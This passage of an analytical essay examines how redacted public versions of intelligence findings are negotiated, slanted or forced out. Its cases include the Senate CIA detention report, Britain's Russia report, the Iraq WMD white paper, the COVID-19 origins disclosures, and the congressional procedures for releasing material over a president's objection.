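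Udall replied that earlier official reports, including those on the September 11 attacks and the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, had used pseudonyms safely. The committee had asked the CIA to identify any passage where a pseudonym would expose an undercover officer, and he said the agency could not name one. If so, the CIA had reason to be cautious with particular passages, but hardly to remove every officer's pseudonym.

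The White House sided with the CIA, and the officers' pseudonyms were removed. The report kept the pseudonyms Swigert and Dunbar for the two contract psychologists who had designed the interrogation methods, and the code name Cobalt for one notorious prison. Readers could follow the contractors through the report, but often could not tell whether the same CIA officer was behind several decisions. Udall thought this was unfair to the rest of the agency's staff, because a small number of officers had been largely responsible and the published text made the whole CIA look guilty.

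#### The settlement

Feinstein had hoped to publish by the end of September. In late October The Intercept reported that the talks had gone on for three months without a sign of agreement. A committee aide blamed the CIA for refusing to restore crucial passages, and the CIA blamed the Senate. In November the Republicans won control of the Senate, so Feinstein would lose the committee chair in January. Anyone in the executive branch who wanted to prevent the report's release now only had to prolong the talks until then.

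On December 8 the White House counsel, Neil Eggleston, sent Feinstein a version that was more than 93% declassified. He wrote that the two sides had worked through over 400 of the committee's requests. Feinstein published that version the next day, though she had considered waiting until things were calmer abroad. The administration had warned that it needed time to protect American staff and buildings overseas.

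The blacked-out share fell by roughly half, from about 15% to less than 7%, but the agencies may not have conceded all of this. In a court declaration for the CIA, Higgins (2015) noted that the committee also changed the summary during the review, and replacing a secret phrase with a harmless one also lowers the blacked-out share. The percentages also give every word equal weight, although one missing name can make a whole chapter hard to follow.

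The committee lost on some other points. According to Udall, the White House withheld about 9,400 CIA documents from the investigation without formally claiming executive privilege. The full report also stayed secret. Feinstein had sent copies to the White House, the CIA and four other parts of the executive branch, hoping officials would learn from it. Her Republican successor, Richard Burr, asked for them back in January 2015, and agencies returned several in 2017. By then President Obama had placed one copy in his presidential papers, which made it harder to destroy every copy. A lawsuit to obtain the full text failed.

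### The British procedure and the Russia report

British law gives the prime minister more control over a committee's report, but the steps before it reaches the prime minister are more orderly. The Intelligence and Security Committee first sends its draft to the agencies, which can correct factual errors but cannot change opinions or conclusions. The agencies then request redactions and must show what harm publishing each one would cause. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the head of the agency must explain why in person, and they settle the wording at that meeting.

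According to its *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014), the Intelligence and Security Committee marks each deletion with three asterisks and otherwise publishes the same text as the classified version, so that Parliament and the public can see where something is missing. This practice rules out the invisible redactions that Rockefeller complained about in Washington.

The report then goes to the prime minister. Under section 3 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee must leave out anything that the prime minister considers prejudicial to the continued work of the agencies or of other bodies that the committee oversees. The prime minister must consult the committee first but doesn't need its agreement, and the section provides no appeal. Political embarrassment is not a ground for removal, though the prime minister decides whether the test is met. The committee must state in the published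 report whether it has left anything out under this rule, and it may send the excluded matter to the prime minister in a separate secret report.

The Act sets no deadline for the prime minister's decision. By convention the committee asks for an answer within ten working days, and it then needs about three weeks for proofreading, printing and similar work.

#### Nine months for a finished report

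The committee finished a report on the threat from Russia in March 2019. Its chair was Dominic Grieve, a former Conservative who was sitting as an independent by the autumn. The agencies and the Cabinet Office took until early October to agree on the redactions, and the report reached Prime Minister Boris Johnson on October 17. Parliament would stop sitting on November 5 ahead of an election, and there would then be no committee until the next Parliament appointed one.

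On that last day Grieve demanded an explanation in the House of Commons, in an exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee Report on Russia* (2019). Christopher Pincher, a Foreign Office minister, answered that reports usually took about six weeks to get from the prime minister's office to publication. He cited two examples from 2018, when the prime minister had taken 20 and 27 days to reply. Johnson had so far taken 19 days, so Pincher was right that the wait was not unusually long.

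But Pincher had no good answer to Grieve's other point, that the agencies had said that morning that publication would not harm their work. Committee members from both main parties said that officials had cleared the text. Pincher repeated that the prime minister had a duty to consider the report carefully, and did not identify any passage that still worried anyone. Opposition MPs speculated about Russian links to Conservative donors and to Johnson's chief adviser. David Davis, a Conservative, told the minister that the delay was creating a vacuum for "paranoid fantasies" to fill.

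Johnson approved the report soon after winning the December election. The government then maintained that the report belonged to the committee and was not for ministers to publish, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*. This was true, but there was no committee, and Johnson had yet to nominate its new members. The House of Commons Petitions Committee (2020) told Johnson that more than 100,000 people had signed a petition for the report's release by early July 2020. Parliament had a new committee on July 14. The committee published the report, the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Russia* (2020), a week later, 278 days after Johnson had received it.

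The political scientist Andrew Defty argued in LSE's *The delayed publication of the Russia Report demonstrates why reform is needed* that the approval stage gives a prime minister control over timing, even without the power to cut embarrassing material. The Russia case supports his argument. Whatever Johnson's motive, voters went to the polls without a report that the agencies had already cleared. BBC News (2020) reported that the committee saw "no reason" for the delay, while Johnson's office denied holding the report back.

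The published text criticised the government for underestimating the Russian threat, but it had large gaps. The committee had asked the agencies about 14 deaths in Britain that journalists had linked to Russia, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Russia report* noted that all of the committee's conclusions on them were redacted. Readers could tell that the committee had reached a view on the deaths, but not whether it thought Russia was responsible.

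### The 28 pages

A visible gap in a published report can cause trouble for much longer than nine months. In December 2002 the House and Senate intelligence committees completed a joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks. They published a redacted version, more than 800 pages long, in July 2003. The Bush administration had refused to release one chapter, which became known as "the 28 pages". President Bush said that publishing it would reveal sources and methods and could compromise an investigation.

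The chapter was known to concern Saudi Arabia, the home country of 15 of the 19 hijackers, and many people inferred that it proved Saudi involvement in the attacks. Saudi officials asked the administration to publish the pages so that they could respond to them, and dozens of senators also asked for publication. Bob Graham, the Florida Democrat who had co-chaired the inquiry, repeatedly called for the chapter's release, both in the Senate and for more than a decade after he left. Members of Congress could apply to read it, and several who read it then called for its release.

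The Obama administration declassified most of the chapter in July 2016, and the House intelligence committee published it with some lines still blacked out. The chapter described contacts between some of the hijackers and people in the United States who may have had connections to the Saudi government. The inquiry had reached no final conclusion about these contacts and had presented them as leads that the FBI and CIA needed to investigate. By 2004, the separate 9/11 Commission had followed up many of the leads and reported that it had found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution, or senior Saudi officials individually, had funded al-Qaeda.

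The pages were much more tentative than many people had imagined. They did not settle the argument about Saudi Arabia, and families of the victims continued to pursue the kingdom in court. The administration may have had good reason in 2003 to withhold the pages to protect open investigations, but that reason weakened every year, and no rule required anyone to review the decision.

### The Canadian report on foreign interference

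A redacted report in Canada left the public guessing about individual politicians, as the 28 pages had about a government. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians sends its reports to the prime minister, who can direct it to remove legally privileged information or information whose disclosure would injure national security, national defence or international relations. Asterisks mark the deletions, and the committee summarises what is missing where the text would otherwise be hard to read, according to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

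In March 2024 the committee gave Prime Minister Justin Trudeau a report on attempts by foreign states to interfere in Canadian politics. The public version appeared on June 3, which was fast for such a report. It said the committee had seen troubling intelligence that some parliamentarians were "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign interference. One passage described a former member of Parliament who had maintained a relationship with a foreign intelligence officer and passed on confidential information. The public version did not name the politician or the country.

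Canada's Parliament then had 338 seats in the House of Commons and 105 in the Senate, and anyone who held one could be suspected without being able to prove their innocence. Two party leaders with security clearances read the full version within days and described it in nearly opposite terms. Elizabeth May of the Greens said she was relieved and had found no list of disloyal colleagues. Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats said he was more alarmed than before and that some members had been willing participants. Secrecy rules prevented both from quoting the passages that would have shown who was right.

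The House of Commons asked an existing public inquiry into foreign interference, led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue, who could see the secret intelligence, to examine the allegations. In her final report, in January 2025, she wrote that she had found no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament. She found that a few parliamentarians had shown poor judgement or had questionable relationships with foreign officials, but that the intelligence was less conclusive than the committee's wording suggested and the committee had got some of it wrong. She named nobody, because the people concerned could not see the secret evidence and so could not defend themselves.

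The committee's wording caused part of the damage, since "witting" is a serious accusation to make on incomplete intelligence. The redactions made it worse by leaving the accusation in the text and removing the details that would have let readers judge how strong it was and how few people it concerned. Feinstein had refused to publish in August 2014 because redactions had similarly left the findings intact but removed much of the evidence. A committee that accuses unnamed people could reduce the harm by negotiating to include a few harmless facts, such as how many people it means, whether they still hold office and how confident the agencies are. It could also leave the accusation out until someone can test it.

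### How well negotiation works

The Senate case is decent evidence that negotiation can protect real secrets. Feinstein said the committee had added information to the August version without sacrificing sources and methods. The White House, which had argued against the committee, also said the final version protected national security. The two sides had opposite reasons to complain, which makes their agreement more credible.

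It is harder to say how much the committee won. Some of the text it recovered had been public for years, and the reviewers should never have marked it. If an agency starts by blacking out far more than it needs to, it can give back half and look reasonable, while the committee spends months winning text it was entitled to from the start. The better measure is whether readers could check the committee's main conclusions, and by that measure the committee did fairly well. Udall, who had criticised his own party's president over the redactions, thought the published summary told the story it needed to tell. Rockefeller was less satisfied and said significant parts of the story were still redacted.

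Colleagues gave Feinstein much of the credit, and her decisions support that view. She could have published the August version and pointed out that 85% of it was readable. Instead, she publicly rejected it and kept negotiating until a month before she lost the chair. Burr's attempt to recall the full report suggests that the talks might have ended differently if they had continued into the new year.

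Determination was not enough for Graham or Grieve, however. Graham faced a president who refused to release the chapter, and the next president took more than seven years to publish it. Grieve had the agencies' consent but ran out of time, and he had lost his seat in the election by the time the report came out. Feinstein had the support of a committee majority. The president had also ended the CIA program in his first days in office and said he wanted the summary published. Even with that support, she needed eight months. A committee investigating something the sitting president still defends would start from a much weaker position.

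## Public versions written by the executive, by choice or by law

Often there is no committee report to negotiate over, and executive branch officials write the public text themselves, either because they want the finding known or because a statute requires it. In both cases, they choose the wording and usually the timing. Classification rules give readers little protection against a misleading summary, since they require only that the public text contain no secrets.

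### The Iraq white paper

In September 2002 the Bush administration was building its case for invading Iraq, and Congress was about to vote on authorising war. Senators on the intelligence committee asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. Estimates commonly take months, but the agencies finished this one in a few weeks, on October 1. Three days later the CIA published an unclassified counterpart, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which became known as the white paper.

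Both versions stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but the white paper left out much of the doubt. On chemical weapons, the classified text began "Although we have little specific information" and then estimated a stockpile of 100 to 500 metric tons. The white paper dropped that opening and gave the amount as "a few hundred metric tons". The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* compared this passage and others, including one on Iraq's ability to deliver biological weapons, to which someone had added the phrase "potentially against the U.S. homeland". A Senate aide told the newspaper that neither Tenet nor the official who oversaw the estimate could explain who had added it.

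The white paper also left out "we judge" and "we assess" throughout, so it presented opinions as facts. Officials told the Senate committee that they had removed the phrases "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper was supposed to represent the whole government. That might explain why they dropped "we", but an editor who only wanted to avoid the pronoun could still have written that little specific information was available.

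The dissents were much weaker in the public version. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* highlights the classified passages it omitted. In one, the Air Force's intelligence director disagreed that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons, and thought their small size pointed to reconnaissance. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. Other agencies believed Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but Energy Department experts thought the tubes probably had another purpose.

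The white paper acknowledged some disagreement. It attributed the judgment on drones to "most analysts" and mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. But readers could not tell that the doubters included the Air Force, which knew the most about drones, and the Energy Department, which knew the most about centrifuges.

Bob Graham, who later campaigned for the release of the 28 pages, chaired the Senate committee at the time. He had read both versions and asked Tenet to release more. On October 7 Tenet declassified several further sentences, including a judgment that Iraq seemed for now to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. Congress authorised the war later that week.

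#### What the Senate committee concluded

The Senate committee's 511-page review, published in July 2004, concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented" the intelligence agencies' judgments to the public. Senator Rockefeller, by then the committee's vice chairman, pointed out that the changes had all made Iraq seem more dangerous. That pattern is better evidence against an innocent explanation than any single edit, because careless work would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

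Even a white paper that accurately summarized the classified estimate would have been wrong. The same review found that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting", according to Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The agencies had told their cleared readers with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. An accurate summary would have repeated this mistake to the public, but it would also have included good reasons to doubt the finding, which would have been useful before a vote on war.

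Nobody has established how the two texts came to differ, and the committee's staff were still trying to find out after a year of investigation. The white paper began as a separate document. The National Security Council, which advises the president, asked for it in May 2002, and the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, found a draft from July, two months before the senators requested an estimate. Officials later merged that draft with declassified parts of the estimate. The archive infers that the publicity campaign came first and the analysis followed. The dates are consistent with that, but also with a rushed job in which nobody reconciled the old draft with the newer, more careful estimate.

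Corrections came too late to affect the vote. The White House released excerpts of the classified estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion, when critics were accusing it of exaggerating the threat. King (2003), a Republican representative from New York, put them in the Congressional Record as proof of the agencies' "consensus view" that Iraq was trying to rebuild its nuclear program, although the excerpts included the State Department's dissent. The National Security Archive noted that when the committee published its review, parts of its discussion of the white paper were blacked out while the CIA considered whether to declassify them. The committee did not finish examining the administration's own public statements until 2008. Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reported that the committee found several claims about Iraqi weapons were not supported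 by the intelligence available at the time.

### The Iran key judgments

In December 2007 the same administration published a finding that hurt its own case. President Bush had warned that a nuclear-armed Iran could lead to a third world war, but in their new estimate the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003.

This time, officials released the estimate's key judgments largely as the analysts had written them for cleared readers. The public text kept the phrases "we judge" and "we assess" and defined high, moderate and low confidence. It recorded that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the estimates, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons program. A table showed where the new judgments differed from those of 2005.

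The release was still a choice. That October, Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, had told his agencies that they should not normally declassify key judgments. Officials made an exception because the government's earlier public statements were based on the old assessment. Bush later wrote that he had also expected the new assessment to leak.

Even an accurate text misled many readers. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" covered only weapon design and secret uranium enrichment. Iran was still enriching uranium openly, and obtaining enriched uranium is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. Headlines reported that the program had stopped, and many people concluded that the danger had passed. McConnell told the Senate two months later that, with more time, he would have described the program differently. Analysts had written the key judgments for officials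 who already knew about the open enrichment. A public version may need extra explanation, but adding it gives the drafter another chance to slant the text.

### Release "in unclassified form"

Congress can require a public version instead of relying on the executive to volunteer one. American statutes usually do this with a standard sentence: the report "shall be submitted in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex". Defence and intelligence acts repeat it many times each year.

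The sentence sets no test for what belongs in the annex, so officials can answer the main question in one vague paragraph and put everything specific in the annex. It also does not set a minimum length or require dissents. It governs only the form in which a report goes to Congress, so an unclassified report can remain unpublished in a committee's files unless another provision requires publication.

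Congress can set more exact requirements. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the U.S. Congress (2025) ordered a new intelligence estimate on the Western Hemisphere and required the Director of National Intelligence to post an unclassified summary of its key findings on a public website at the same time as producing the estimate. The director still decides which findings are key, and the provision does not mention dissents.

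#### The Khashoggi assessment

In October 2018 Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in the United States, inside his country's consulate in Istanbul. In December 2019 Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to report on which Saudi officials had known of the killing in advance or taken part in it, using the standard wording that requires an unclassified report but allows a classified annex.

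The deadline passed in January 2020. In February the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sent Congress the classified annex that the law allowed, but not the report it was supposed to accompany. ODNI told legislators that it could provide nothing more in unclassified form without endangering sources and methods.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, raised the matter in January 2021 at the confirmation hearing of Avril Haines, President Biden's nominee for director. She promised to follow the law. ODNI published the assessment on February 26, 2021, more than 13 months late.

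The text was only a few pages long. The agencies assessed that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. They gave general reasons, including the prince's control over decisions in the kingdom and the involvement of a close adviser and members of his bodyguard, but cited no intercepted calls or informants. ODNI soon replaced the file with a version that listed 18 people as complicit instead of 21, saying it had included three names by mistake.

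The assessment is a good example of separating a finding from its evidence, and it casts doubt on the 2020 refusal. The published reasons were so general that ODNI could probably have released most of them that year, though some sources may have become less sensitive since. The clearest change between the two decisions was of president, from Trump, who had defended the crown prince, to Biden, who had promised to be tougher on Saudi Arabia.

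### The COVID-19 Origin Act

Congress left less room for discretion in its next major order, the *COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023* (2023). The House passed the bill 419 to 0, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to declassify COVID-19 origins information*, and President Biden signed it on March 20, 2023. The Act gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to declassify "any and all information" on potential links between the pandemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied coronaviruses. The director then had to send Congress an unclassified report containing all of that information, with only the redactions needed to protect sources and methods. The Act did not mention a classified annex.

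In his *Statement on Signing the COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023* (2023), Biden promised to release as much as possible "consistent with my constitutional authority" to prevent disclosures that would harm national security. That exception is considerably wider than one for sources and methods. Before the deadline, Hawley (2023), the Missouri Republican who had introduced the bill with Senator Mike Braun of Indiana, objected that the Act did not allow it.

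ODNI (2023) published its report on June 23, five days after the deadline, with five pages of substance followed by definitions. The intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of the virus. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought natural exposure to an infected animal most likely, the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and one other agency could not decide. The agencies knew of no specific accident at the institute that could have started the pandemic, though they thought some of its researchers had probably taken inadequate precautions with similar viruses.

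These were real findings, and the split between agencies was more candid than anything in the Iraq white paper. But the Act had asked for a good deal more. It listed seven facts that the director had to declassify about each researcher at the institute who had fallen ill in autumn 2019:

| Required for each researcher | What ODNI published |
|---|---|
| Name | Nothing |
| Symptoms | A general description covering the whole group |
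| Date the symptoms began | Autumn 2019 |
| Role at the institute | Nothing specific |
| Work on or exposure to coronaviruses | Some had studied animal respiratory viruses, but the agencies could not confirm that any had handled live viruses before falling ill |
| Hospital visits | No sign of hospitalisation for COVID-like symptoms; one person may have been in hospital for another condition |
| Other signs of serious illness | Nothing |

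ODNI put the information it considered too sensitive to publish in a classified annex and stated that the annex was consistent with the public text. That may well be true, but because the public text was a newly written summary, readers could not see how much had been left out. If officials had released existing documents with redactions, readers could have seen where material was missing.

Hawley and Braun (2023) wrote to Haines four days later that she had missed the deadline, published after business hours and produced "a paltry five pages". They accused the administration of protecting its relations with China and gave her seven business days to try again. She published no fuller report.

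The senators were right about the text of the Act, but their explanation is more speculative because officials had other possible reasons for caution. A detailed account of one researcher's symptoms could reveal who had reported them. Naming people because of ordinary cold symptoms could also have been unfair to them, although Congress had not allowed redactions for that reason.

#### Congress tries again

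Congress repeated the order in December 2025, in the same defence act that required the Western Hemisphere estimate. Besides the laboratory, the new provision covered natural origins and China's efforts to obstruct investigations. It gave ODNI and the agencies 180 days to comply.

The new Act's main improvement was that it required officials to release the "intelligence products" themselves. The earlier Act had called for information, which officials could put in their own words. U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning newsroom that has sued several agencies for these records, writes in *Congress orders spy agencies to consider declassifying evidence on COVID origins* that an earlier Senate draft had again asked for a report. Negotiators also dropped a requirement to release the names of coronavirus researchers. The final text allowed redactions to protect sources, methods and information about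 Americans, but only if both the director and the head of the agency that produced the document considered them necessary. The intelligence committees were to receive unredacted copies.

On June 18, 2026, two days after the deadline and on the eve of her departure, Director Gabbard released nearly 400 pages, including a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre in California. The laboratory's analysts had found that Wuhan had all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, they gave equal weight to that possibility, natural emergence and the escape of a natural virus.

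The Livermore assessment supports the senators' complaint about the first report. It concerned potential links between the institute and the pandemic, and officials could evidently release much of it, but the public waited three more years to see it. James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on a declassification task force under Gabbard, went further in testimony that Paul and Johnson (2026), two Republican committee chairmen, forwarded to the CIA. He had read internal messages and thousands of pages of relevant material, and he believed that Haines's office had made no serious effort to declassify any of it. He told senators that officials had "decided to write a different paper", according to *Whistleblower Testifies That Biden Admin Violated Hawley Law* (2026), published by Senator Hawley's office. A CIA spokesperson called his testimony "dishonest political theater", and Erdman conceded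 that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up.

The 2026 release also brought back the problem of the Iraq white paper. Gabbard's office titled the documents *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which presents a laboratory origin as fact. The office accused Anthony Fauci, who had led the government's infectious disease institute, of manipulating the intelligence and lying to Congress. The released emails showed less than this, as U.S. Right to Know reported, even though the group has long pressed for scrutiny of the laboratory. Analysts had discussed Fauci's views and received briefings from him but had also debated both theories. In July 2021 they considered asking him to review an assessment but decided against it because he would appear to have a conflict of interest.

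Fauci has denied misleading Congress, and the agencies still had not agreed on the origin of the virus, according to Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*. Readers could compare Gabbard's claims with the documents, whereas readers in 2002 had only the white paper.

How much remains secret is in dispute. ODNI released other records in June in response to a lawsuit, but substantially blacked them out despite both laws, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. In November Erdman, by then retired, challenged ODNI's claim that it could release no more. He said the intelligence reports he had seen stayed readable after redaction, according to Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026).

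### Publishing the opinions of a secret court

Officials have less room to slant a finding when someone outside the executive wrote it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance for intelligence purposes, mostly in secret and usually after hearing only from the government. Its opinions can change what a public law means. Starting in 2006, the court accepted that a statute allowing the FBI to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation covered the phone records of nearly all Americans. The public did not learn of that interpretation until a leak in 2013.

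Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The act requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the attorney general, to review for declassification every opinion of the court or its appeals court that contains a significant interpretation of law. The director must then publish it "to the greatest extent practicable", with redactions where necessary. If national security rules out even a redacted version, the attorney general must write a public summary of the interpretation and state that the summary is not part of the court's opinion.

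The duty has produced some embarrassing disclosures. In April 2017 a judge criticised the National Security Agency for an institutional "lack of candor" about improper searches of Americans' communications, and the government published the opinion about two weeks later. In October 2018 another judge ruled that the FBI's rules for searching such data violated both the surveillance law and the Constitution. That opinion took almost a year to appear, partly because the government appealed and lost.

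The 2015 law had no deadline, so officials could keep an opinion out of a current debate and still comply by releasing it later. Congress added a 180-day limit in 2024, but it runs from the start of the declassification review, not the date of the opinion. Officials also make the initial decision about whether an interpretation is significant. The attorney general must separately send such opinions to the intelligence and judiciary committees within 45 days, so at least some legislators can notice when one has not been made public.

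### What legislators can do

Every summary leaves something out, so a statute can't ban selective release outright, but legislators can make it easier to catch. Graham obtained extra sentences from Tenet because he had read both texts and could point to what was missing. Few of his colleagues could have done the same. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the estimate's five-page summary before the vote. A committee could have its cleared staff compare the classified and public versions before a vote and tell the whole chamber, without revealing secrets, whether the public one is faithful.

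A statute can also require the public version to include the agencies' confidence levels, any dissents, and the names of the dissenting agencies. These details seldom reveal a source, and the Iran estimate and the COVID report included many of them without obvious harm. Congress could ask the analysts who wrote the classified text to certify that the public version matches it. Certification would not correct a bad estimate, but it would make it harder to add claims that the classified text does not contain, as an unknown editor did with a phrase about the homeland in the 2002 white paper on Iraq.

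Agencies can comply with a disclosure law while revealing little, partly because of how the law is worded. Officials can satisfy an order for "information" with a summary, but an order for particular documents is harder to evade. A committee that receives unredacted copies can judge whether each deletion was necessary, and a deadline works better if it runs from an event that the agency doesn't control. Congress can also have people outside the agencies review the records, as it did in the 1992 law on records of President Kennedy's assassination.

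Even a well-drafted order needs someone to enforce it. Wyden got a commitment on the Khashoggi report because Haines needed the Senate's votes to be confirmed. Hawley and Braun wrote to her after she had the job, and could threaten only to call her to testify. Congress has more leverage through the budget, since it can withhold part of an office's money until a report arrives. A president may also claim, as Biden did, that the Constitution allows him to withhold what a statute orders him to release. That claim is strongest for an informant's identity and much weaker for a bare conclusion or the name of an agency that disagrees with it, so an order limited to conclusions and the names of dissenting agencies is more likely to survive a dispute.

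## Publication without the executive's consent

Congress can order officials to release a finding, but it can also publish one itself. Both chambers have rules that let their intelligence committees do this over the president's objection. A legislator can also read a classified finding into the record, and an insider can give one to a newspaper.

### Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400

The Senate created its intelligence committee on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22, according to Kaiser's *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1978). Section 8 of the resolution, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Procedure for the 117th Congress*, lets the committee publish any information it holds if it decides that publication would serve the public interest. When the executive branch has supplied classified information and wants it kept secret, the procedure has seven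 steps:

1. Any member of the committee can ask for a vote on publication, and the committee must hold it within five days.
2. If the committee votes to publish, it notifies the Senate's majority and minority leaders and consults them.
3. The committee notifies the president and waits five days. If the president does not object in that time, it may publish.
4. To stop publication, the president must object personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
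5. The committee, by majority vote, or the two party leaders acting together may then refer the question to the full Senate. If nobody refers it, the information stays secret.
6. The committee's chair reports a question that the committee has referred by the next day the Senate sits. On the fourth sitting day after the report, or earlier if the leaders agree, the Senate goes into closed session to consider it.
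7. By the ninth sitting day after the report at the latest, the Senate votes in open session, without debate and without revealing the information. It can order publication of all or part of the material, forbid it, or leave the final decision to the committee.

The Section 8 process takes about a month if nobody delays it, far less time than the negotiations over the CIA detention report. It also makes the president personally responsible for a refusal and gives the Senate the final decision. But a senator who wants to publish needs a majority in the committee and, if the president objects, usually another on the Senate floor.

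In a memo on the resolution, the CIA called section 8 procedurally "as good as the Executive branch could have hoped for", but thought it could raise constitutional questions. That February, President Gerald Ford had told Congress that no single committee or chamber could overrule the executive by publishing its secrets.

According to Point of Order (2014), a blog on congressional law, the full Senate had apparently never voted on a release under section 8 by August 2014, perhaps partly because the procedure is so elaborate. The Senate added the consultation with party leaders only in 2004, presumably so that they could try to settle the dispute before anyone formally notified the president. In August 2014, Senator Feinstein was fighting over redactions to the detention report, and she later settled that dispute without using section 8. The possibility of a vote may still have helped her,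 since the White House could not assume that refusing would end the matter.

The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes the committee's power as a power to declassify information, but the resolution uses the word "disclose". An agency could therefore argue that the published information remained formally classified, even though the public could read it.

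### The House procedure

The House adopted its own version in 1977, now clause 11(g) of Rule X in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives*. It has the same deadline for a committee vote, the same five-day wait and the same test for a presidential objection. The main differences are in what happens around the objection:

| Stage | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Before notifying the president | Committee consults both party leaders | No consultation required |
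| Referring an objection to the chamber | Committee, or both leaders together | Committee only, with a recommendation |
| Closed session | Required after referral | Only if the House passes a motion for one |
| Debate | Can last several days | Two hours |
| Possible results | Publish all or part, forbid publication, or let the committee decide | Approve the committee's recommendation or send it back |

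The House procedure can stall at more points. If the committee's chair does not move for a closed session within four sitting days, any representative can do so, but the House votes on that motion without debate. A majority can therefore refuse to hear the matter. If the House rejects the committee's recommendation, the question returns to the committee and may never be resolved.

However, the clause restricts only the committee. A 1980 precedent confirms that the House can decide for itself to release material that a member has properly presented to it in secret session.

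### The assassination report

The best-known release over a president's objection came before either procedure existed. In 1975 a temporary Senate committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, investigated whether the CIA had tried to kill foreign leaders. The CIA opened its top-secret files in return for a chance to review the draft report, according to the National Security Archive (2025). After the review, CIA Director William Colby urged President Ford to block publication. An aide gave Ford several options, including cooperating or seeking limits on the report's distribution, and Ford chose to oppose any publication.

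In his *Letter to the Chairman and Members of the Senate Select Committee* (1975), dated October 31, Ford called assassination abhorrent but warned that publishing the report would do "grievous damage" to the country and endanger people named in it. The Church Committee (1975) replied on November 4 that it had considered his letter and would publish anyway, after showing the report to the full Senate.

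The Senate met behind closed doors at nine o'clock on the morning of November 20. The same day, Ford repeated his objection in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Concerning the Report of the Senate Select Committee* (1975) and asked the Senate to support him. According to the Congressional Record's *Proceedings in Closed Session* (1975), Church told his colleagues that the committee had reconfirmed its decision with one abstention and no votes against. He said the committee would release the report that afternoon, and he did not ask for permission. The senators ended the session without a vote, and the committee published the report.

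The committee considered the risk to individuals. The administration asked it to remove certain names, and it replaced more than half of them with titles or pseudonyms. It kept the names of people central to the story, including senior officials and some of the organised crime figures the CIA had used. Church also argued that part of the story had already leaked, and that rumours were unfair to the people involved.

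The report described plots against Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of Congo, among others, with such means as poison pens and exploding seashells. In February 1976, Ford issued an executive order banning political assassination. Publication had changed the policy within three months. Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive credits Church with ending the officially sanctioned murder of foreign leaders for nearly half a century, which is generous, since American aircraft bombed the Libyan leader's compound in 1986.

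### The House votes to keep a report secret

The parallel House investigation ended very differently. Its chair, Otis Pike, was a New York Democrat who had a much worse relationship with the White House. In September 1975 his committee published CIA material on the 1973 Middle East war over the agency's objections. The material included four words about the Egyptian army's communications security that officials said revealed that the United States was listening. The administration stopped giving the committee documents. According to the National Security Archive (2017), the confrontation came close to a constitutional showdown.

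The administration resumed deliveries after the committee accepted that the president could block publication of classified material unless a court overruled him. Pike insisted that this deal did not cover the committee's final report, while his opponents said it did. In January 1976 the committee voted to publish the report without the president's approval.

On January 29 the House voted 246 to 124 to overrule the committee. According to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, the committee could file its report but could not publish classified material unless the president certified that doing so would not endanger intelligence activities. Many representatives had not read the report. Some thought Congress should keep a promise made to obtain documents, which was a respectable reason to vote against publication whatever the report contained.

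The report soon became public despite the vote. Someone gave a copy to Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, who passed it to the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly that published the text on February 16. Investigators never identified Schorr's source, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). Schorr lost his job and faced possible jail time for contempt of Congress, as Today in Civil Liberties History's *The CIA Report the President Doesn’t Want You to Read* recounts. He refused to name his source, and the House ethics committee narrowly decided against recommending a contempt citation. The House has never officially released the report.

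### The 2018 memos

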